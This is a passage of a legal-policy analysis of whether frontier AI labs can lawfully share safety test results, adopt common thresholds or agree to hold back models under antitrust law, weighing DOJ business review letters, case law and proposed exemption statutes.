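The independent body might get some legal protection as a standards development organisation. Felstead notes that courts judge such organisations under the rule of reason while they develop standards. But the body would need open and balanced procedures to qualify, and the protection wouldn't cover the companies that take part.

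Some people who follow antitrust policy support a favourable answer. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel thought a standard-setting organisation might deal with AI safety under existing law. ICLE asked the agencies to confirm that they will apply the rule of reason favourably to safety standards that stay "open and nondiscriminatory".

The DOJ would probably clear (b) if outsiders set the threshold and each lab decided for itself what to do when a model crossed it. A lab might add safeguards, delay the launch, or launch anyway and explain why. If the labs promised one another a particular response, the DOJ would have to consider (b) and (c) together.

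### Why safety doesn't excuse a restriction

The labs can defend (a) and (b) without asking the DOJ to trade competition for safety. Part (c) is different because its purpose is to keep a product from customers who want it.

The main obstacle is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The case concerned an ethics rule, adopted by the society in 1964, that barred engineers from giving clients prices they could use to compare engineers. Clients had to choose an engineer on background and reputation before discussing the fee. If a client insisted on seeing prices first, the engineer had to withdraw.

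The government sued in 1972. The society replied that engineers under pressure to offer the lowest price would do inferior work and endanger the public. The trial court never examined whether that was true, and the Supreme Court agreed that it didn't need to.

Justice John Paul Stevens explained that courts use the rule of reason to decide whether a restriction promotes or suppresses competition, not whether competition is good for the public, because Congress has already decided that it is. Congress assumed that competition improves safety and quality as well as prices. Cars, drugs and aircraft parts can cause serious harm if companies make them badly, so exceptions for dangerous products would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". An industry that wants such an exception has to ask Congress.

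The Court didn't object to a client putting safety ahead of a low price, or to an engineer refusing to quote a price before understanding the job. The society broke the law by making those decisions for everyone. By the same reasoning, A can hold back its own model for 90 days, or forever, but it can't agree with B and C that they will all do so.

O'Keefe notes that the engineers' defence closely resembles the argument for AI companies to stop racing. In both arguments, competition pushes careful people to cut corners, which harms the public.

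The Supreme Court unanimously applied the same reasoning in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986). Dental insurers wanted to pay only for the cheapest adequate treatment, so they asked dentists for x-rays to check what patients needed. The federation told its members not to send x-rays with insurance claims. It had fewer than 100 members, but they included nearly all the dental specialists around Anderson, Indiana, and about two thirds of the dentists around Lafayette.

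The dentists argued that x-rays alone aren't enough for a diagnosis, so insurers might refuse to pay for treatment that patients needed. The Court thought this was essentially the engineers' argument that customers with the information they want will make dangerous choices. The dentists also had no evidence that the insurers' decisions had harmed anyone.

In one respect this case is worse for the labs than the engineers' case, because the dentists lost even under the rule of reason. The FTC didn't have to analyse the market in detail or prove that anyone had paid more, because it had shown that insurers in those areas couldn't get the x-rays they asked for. So even if A, B and C escaped the per se rule, a plaintiff could point to a finished model that customers wanted and couldn't buy.

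The dentists' case also matters for (a). If A, B and C agreed to keep all their test results secret, a customer couldn't get them from any of the three. That would be uncomfortably similar to the dentists' agreement to withhold x-rays. The request should make clear that each lab remains free to publish its own results.

### How safety can still count

The labs' best reply is that some safety measures improve the product or help the market work better, and so benefit competition. The Supreme Court allowed for this argument in both cases. In a footnote in the engineers' case, it noted that courts had upheld safety-related limits on how companies market a product, provided the limits didn't harm competition and were reasonably connected to protecting the public or avoiding liability. In the dentists' case, it would have considered a "countervailing procompetitive virtue", such as a more efficient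 market.

O'Keefe relies mainly on *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), which also confirmed the FTC's jurisdiction over some non-profits. The association restricted how its members could advertise low prices. The Supreme Court thought the restrictions might plausibly help competition, because patients find it hard to compare dentists and misleading advertisements make it harder. It therefore required a fuller examination before the restrictions could be condemned.

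Customers probably know even less about AI models than about dentists. A company choosing between A's and B's models can't easily run 20 simulated break-ins on each. If both labs use the same test and publish the results, the company can compare them, and each lab has a stronger reason to make its models safer. This is a good argument for (b). It also supports (a), especially if the labs can show that shared reports led them to fix flaws their own staff had missed.

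The argument is much weaker for (c). Once customers know that a model crossed the threshold, they can decide whether to use it. The labs would have to argue that customers also need protection from that choice, an argument that failed for the engineers and dentists.

The labs could answer that many of the people at risk aren't customers. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) suggests that a court might be more lenient with a monitored pause because AI risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders. O'Keefe reads *California Dental* as requiring that the benefits reach consumers, which weighs against that argument.

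O'Keefe's reading seems closer to the case law. A badly designed bridge can also kill people who never hired an engineer, and the Court made no exception for that risk. The potential scale of an AI disaster is a better reason for Congress to act than for the DOJ to assume that courts will change the test.

O'Keefe suggests a different design, in which AI engineers form a professional body whose code of ethics forbids them to build unsafe AI. The closest precedent is *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1983), about a medical ethics rule that discouraged doctors from working with chiropractors. A federal appeals court refused to condemn the rule per se because the doctors said they were protecting patients, but the association lost the case in 1987. O'Keefe claims only that a court might apply the rule of reason to an AI engineers' code, not that the code would survive.

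A, B and C would be in a weaker position than such a professional body. They sell the models and could profit from a hold, because it might give them more time to earn money from their old ones.

### Holding models back for 90 days

The labs would have to explain what triggers the hold, why it lasts 90 days and whether anyone can end it early. On the DOJ's faster track, they would also submit business plans from the past two years. Those plans would show which launches a similar rule might have delayed and how much the labs had expected to earn from those launches.

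This part of the request is specific, and the DOJ has probably never answered one like it, but that would not help much because the DOJ can accept a request and still decline to give a view.

A fixed period is especially hard to defend. Suppose A plans to launch a model on March 1, but the model breaks into nine networks. A adds new safeguards, and by March 15 the model breaks into only two. Under the agreement, customers still have to wait until May 30, even though the last 76 days do little for safety. Ending the hold as soon as the model passes a new test would improve the plan, but the labs would still be agreeing not to sell a product.

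The 90-day limit wouldn't make the agreement lawful either. In the engineers' case, the Supreme Court discussed *Mitchel v. Reynolds* (1711), in which the seller of a bakery promised not to compete with the buyer for a limited time in one area. The promise was lawful because it made the bakery easier to sell and its limits kept it from being too broad. The labs' hold isn't part of a sale or similar deal.

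A time limit would be easier to defend if it were part of the testing programme itself, such as a limit on how long staff who have seen a rival's results must stay off product work.

Part (c) is milder than some proposals for a pause, because B and C could keep launching models while A waited. But it has the weakness that Felstead identifies in any effective pause. To make it work, the labs need firm commitments, notices, checks and consequences for cheating, and these also prove that they have an agreement.

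A favourable letter on (c) is therefore very unlikely. DOJ staff would probably tell the labs so informally, and the labs could withdraw the request before the department published anything. If they persisted, the DOJ might decline to state its enforcement intentions. The administration's hostility to a coordinated slowdown gives officials even less reason to risk a favourable letter.

The labs could drop the promise to one another and still keep some of the benefit. The independent body could announce whenever a model crossed the threshold, and each lab could set its own policy in advance. Lab A might wait until its safeguards worked, B might wait 30 days, and C might first release the model only to security companies. But they would have to decide separately. If all three announced the same 90-day policy in the same week, a plaintiff would have good reason to look for an agreement.

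### What European and British authorities would count

Under Article 101(3) in EU law and section 9 in UK law, the labs could present safety as a benefit in its own right, without having to show that a safer model also increases competition. They would still have to prove that users share the benefit and that each restriction is indispensable.

For (a), the labs could point to a 2023 EU regulation on joint research, which Felstead quotes. It describes cooperation as most likely to bring progress when the partners contribute "complementary skills, assets or activities". The labs would have a strong case if A had the best tests for cyberattacks and B the best tests for help with biological weapons. If all three ran much the same tests, the European Commission might doubt that sharing results would add anything.

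If the exchange led A to fix a flaw that exposed its customers' data, the benefit would clearly count. Protection that extended to people who don't use the models would count only if the people protected substantially overlapped with the models' users.

The Commission might well clear (a) and (b), on conditions similar to the DOJ's, though its letters so far concern only what companies buy.

Part (c) would probably fail in the EU too. The regulation that Felstead quotes lists quicker launches among the benefits of joint research, and the hold would delay launches. The labs would also struggle to show that they needed an agreement, that it had to last 90 days, and that enough competition would remain given that they have 75% of the market.

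The CMA might be the most flexible about evidence. It accepted the builders' merchants' shared assessment system, which resembles (b), without firm proof of the benefits. But AI labs could hope for an informal view at most, with no promise about fines, and (c) would clash with the CMA's focus on growth and investment.

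## Is case-by-case guidance better than an exemption, or than nothing?

Individual guidance is probably the best available tool for joint safety testing, because the legality of a testing programme depends on its details and labs can usually wait a few months to start one. It works badly when labs need to act within days, and it can't make an agreed slowdown lawful, which would require legislation.

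### What the Chamber's experts preferred

On November 17, 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published a panel's answers on whether existing antitrust principles could deal with agreements between AI companies to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, or whether the companies needed an exemption or guidance.

The Chamber quotes seven answers. Six oppose an exemption, and the seventh would accept either an exemption or guidance. Four of the six favour guidance, and two of those four mention business review letters.

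This is weak evidence of what antitrust experts in general think. The Chamber is a business lobby, and it doesn't name the people it quotes or say how many answered. Readers can't tell whether any of them advise AI companies, but can still judge their arguments.

The best argument for case-by-case guidance is that it is easier to change than a statute. One contributor feared that Congress would write rules that new technology soon made obsolete, while an agency can easily amend or withdraw guidance. If a statute set a test threshold, for example, Congress would have to pass another law once all new models crossed it. A mistake in a business review letter affects only the companies that requested the letter, and they can ask again.

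The same flexibility makes guidance less secure, as ISS found when the DOJ withdrew its letter after 39 years. That is a tolerable risk for a testing programme, which labs can stop without losing much. It would be a bigger problem for labs that had built a shared facility or merged their safety teams.

Another contributor thought a business review letter "would seem well suited to the issue". That is surprising, because the Chamber had asked about slowing down releases, the kind of cooperation least likely to get a favourable letter. The comment makes more sense if the aim is to find the legal limits, since a refusal would also help identify them. The same contributor wished for more confidence in today's antitrust agencies.

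### How much cooperation does legal doubt prevent?

Felstead makes the main case for legislation. Even if a court would eventually approve a project, a lab's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and state attorneys general who aren't bound by federal policy. The lab would bear those costs, while much of the benefit of safer AI would go to other people, so a cautious lawyer has good reason to advise against the project.

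The best evidence for this concerns the distillation of US models by foreign developers. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes the testimony in support of an exemption bill. Its writers had advised the bill's sponsors through the Law Reform Institute, and Meserole speaks for the industry. Still, he identified a specific conversation that antitrust law had prevented, which most people who ask for clarity don't do.

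Other evidence suggests the problem is smaller. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind worked together on safety for weeks in 2026, and OpenAI saw no need for a waiver. Antitrust law also isn't the only obstacle. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead argues that this was because no lab could be confident the others would follow, and an exemption wouldn't give them that confidence unless they could also check on one another.

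Legal protection would at least show which companies are sincere about wanting to cooperate. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the exemption bill, argues that companies able to coordinate without legal risk "lose the excuse for staying silent". A favourable business review letter would remove much of that excuse without new legislation.

### Three statutes that could do more

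Felstead considers a business review more onerous for labs than relying on new general guidelines, and he thinks federal legislation would be the cleanest solution. The two main proposals in his March 2026 article build on existing statutes.

**The National Cooperative Research and Production Act** dates from 1984 and does not expire. Companies can use its protections for joint research without waiting for approval, but not for a pause, because the act excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead would amend it to allow restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk. These restrictions would need a specific trigger, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability, and a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process.

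That amendment might achieve less than it seems to. Under the act, courts must consider "all relevant factors affecting competition", so a pause would escape the per se rule but still face a test that may give no weight to safety, as in the engineers' case. Congress would also have to tell courts to count safety benefits.

Just Security objects on more practical grounds that formal contracts often don't suit fast-moving research. An engineer who finds a flaw in several companies' models needs to call a rival that day. The act is much more useful for a planned testing programme, which should have a contract anyway.

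The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further and fully exempts companies from antitrust law when they share information about cyber threats or help each other deal with them. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the Act already covers some safety research, but would add an explicit exemption for risks from advanced AI models.

The 2015 act is a less stable model than it looks. Its original term ended in September 2025, and political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency helped delay a long-term renewal, as ArcaMax reported in June 2026. A draft AI bill would extend it through fiscal 2035. Labs that want to rely on the act should first check that the latest extension hasn't run out.

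**The Defense Production Act of 1950** provides a third model, the voluntary agreement. If the president finds conditions that may threaten national defence, officials can organise an agreement among competing companies. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve its purpose. Officials attend the meetings and keep full records. The companies get a defence against antitrust claims for actions they take to carry out the agreement. FEMA set up a voluntary agreement for medical supplies in August 2020. Most of the act needs periodic renewal, but the section on voluntary agreements is permanent.

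This is close to Amodei's request in September that the government mediate the labs' discussions. It would also address much of the concern about secret deals, because officials would be present. But it depends entirely on the administration's support. The White House might organise an agreement against distillation by Chinese companies, which it has already promised to help fight, but it is very unlikely to organise a slowdown that the president opposes.

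States may offer another route. *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that a state government can let AI companies coordinate on safety without breaking federal antitrust law. Since *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court has held that the Sherman Act doesn't apply to a state's own regulation. Private companies share that protection only if the state clearly adopts the policy and actively supervises what they do. California could therefore authorise a pause, but it would need officials who could examine each pause and overrule the labs. This would be demanding for a state agency, and European authorities could still object.

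### The exemption bill of July 2026

On July 23, two senators and two House members, from both parties, introduced a bill modelled on the 2015 act. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, presents it mainly as a defence against Chinese distillation. Google and the Future of Life Institute endorsed the bill. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't on the list of supporters.

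Claims Journal's September account of the senators' proposal described protection for sharing information about dangers. The bill they introduced in July, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), goes much further. It would also let companies agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI if their only purpose is to reduce certain security risks. These include help with biological or cyber weapons, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in dangerous ways. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, proposed a similar exemption, which also mentions delays, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*.

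Suppose labs A, B and C used the bill for their 90-day hold on models that cross the threshold. They would send the DOJ a notice describing the cyber risk and the planned delay. They could then start immediately, because the bill doesn't require the DOJ to approve the plan or reply. The bill also sets no maximum length for a delay.

If a subscriber sued, the labs would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of the delay served another purpose. An email from A's finance team welcoming three more months of income from the old model could seriously weaken their case. The labs might not learn whether the exemption protected them until a court had examined their motives, possibly years later. A business review letter could give them a useful answer about a modest testing programme much sooner, though only about the DOJ's intentions.

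The bill would also give the public less information than a business review does. The DOJ publishes business review requests and letters, but it would have to keep the notice secret and could use it only to decide whether to seek an injunction. Customers and smaller developers might never see what A, B and C had told the government.

Another weakness is in the drafting. The bill states that its protection for sharing information doesn't permit price fixing, boycotts or dividing up markets, but it doesn't state the same for agreed delays. The exclusive-purpose test would probably catch most abuses anyway, and Congress could easily add the missing statement.

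| Tool | Official answer needed first? | Could it cover an agreed delay? | Effect on private antitrust suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOJ business review letter | Yes | Very unlikely | No binding effect |
| 1984 research act | No | No | Can limit damages to the actual loss |
| 2015 cybersecurity act | No | No | Protects covered exchanges |
| July 2026 bill | No, but delays need prior notice | Yes | A defence that companies must prove |
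| Defense Production Act agreement | Yes | Possibly | A defence for carrying out the agreement |

Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. As of early December, no such exemption appears to have become law.

### The case for neither

Some critics of the labs oppose both an exemption and any other special treatment. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". But they also propose a way to structure safety talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington", so their position leaves room for labs to talk under existing antitrust law.

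Business reviews are a good way to expose a lab that asks for an exemption on safety grounds but mainly wants less competition. Such a lab has little reason to send the DOJ its business plans and a full description of the agreement. No AI developer's request for a business review is public, which gives the critics' suspicion some support, although a request could be pending.

In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), law professor Zephyr Teachout argues more broadly that the exemption is one of several requests, along with a special AI regulator and limits on state laws, that would free AI companies from ordinary law. She thinks companies can share safety information without colluding, and that the threat of lawsuits already discourages dangerous products. In her view, investors avoid companies that may have to pay for great harm, and similar pressure from lawsuits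 pushed carmakers and drug companies to make their products safer or disclose the risks.

Liability gives a lab good reason to fix ordinary faults. It is less effective against a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it owns, and damages beyond that give it no further reason to be careful. But Teachout also wants new safety laws, stronger existing ones, and enforcement by many different people in case companies gain influence over the federal government.

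Business review letters fit this view better than an exemption does, because a letter leaves private plaintiffs and state attorneys general free to sue. That is a safeguard for anyone who distrusts the DOJ's judgment, though it is also the letter's main weakness for the labs.

Direct regulation could replace an agreement to slow down. One of the Chamber's contributors wanted rules that apply before companies release their models, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the right incentives. Labs could obey such rules without antitrust risk, but officials might write them badly. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a system that would reward companies for reducing their assessed risk, and admits that subjective assessments leave the system exposed to "government malice and/or incompetence".

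Regulation wouldn't replace all cooperation either. Labs that had to meet a legal safety standard would still learn about new attacks before regulators did, and would want to know what they could legally tell each other.

### Is it worth asking?

Delay is the most obvious drawback of case-by-case guidance. Just Security argues that business reviews and advisory opinions are too slow when cooperation is urgent. This is true for a new attack, unless labs already have clearance for a standing plan or the DOJ offers a faster procedure like the one it used in 2020. The objection is weaker for planned testing. Congress took 20 months to pass the 2015 act after the agencies issued their cybersecurity statement, so labs that wait for an exemption could easily wait longer than labs that ask for a letter.

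Disclosure is harder to avoid, though labs would reveal less by asking about filtered test reports instead of full scores. Preparing an application is hardest for startups, which have few lawyers. A trade association could apply for its members, but the Frontier Model Forum has no startup members, according to Just Security.

**Political influence** could affect refusals and approvals. One of the Chamber's contributors thought agency guidance was, "even now, arguably", a step removed from direct politics. The withdrawal of ISS's letter and the political control of the DOJ's Antitrust Division make that hard to believe. An administration could clear a plan from companies it likes and turn down a similar plan from their rivals.

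But the alternatives are political too. A Defense Production Act agreement needs the president's backing. The July bill would let the attorney general ask a court to stop even a good-faith delay by showing that it was likely to increase AI security risks overall, perhaps because Chinese developers would catch up. Business review letters are at least published, so outsiders can compare a favourable one with earlier letters and notice if its reasoning is unusually generous.

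A public refusal could help plaintiffs and embarrass the labs, which is another reason to prefer the DOJ, where they can withdraw their request in time to avoid one. But withdrawing is also risky, because labs that then went ahead with the same plan would have been warned. They should ask only if they are prepared to drop or change the plan if the answer is no.
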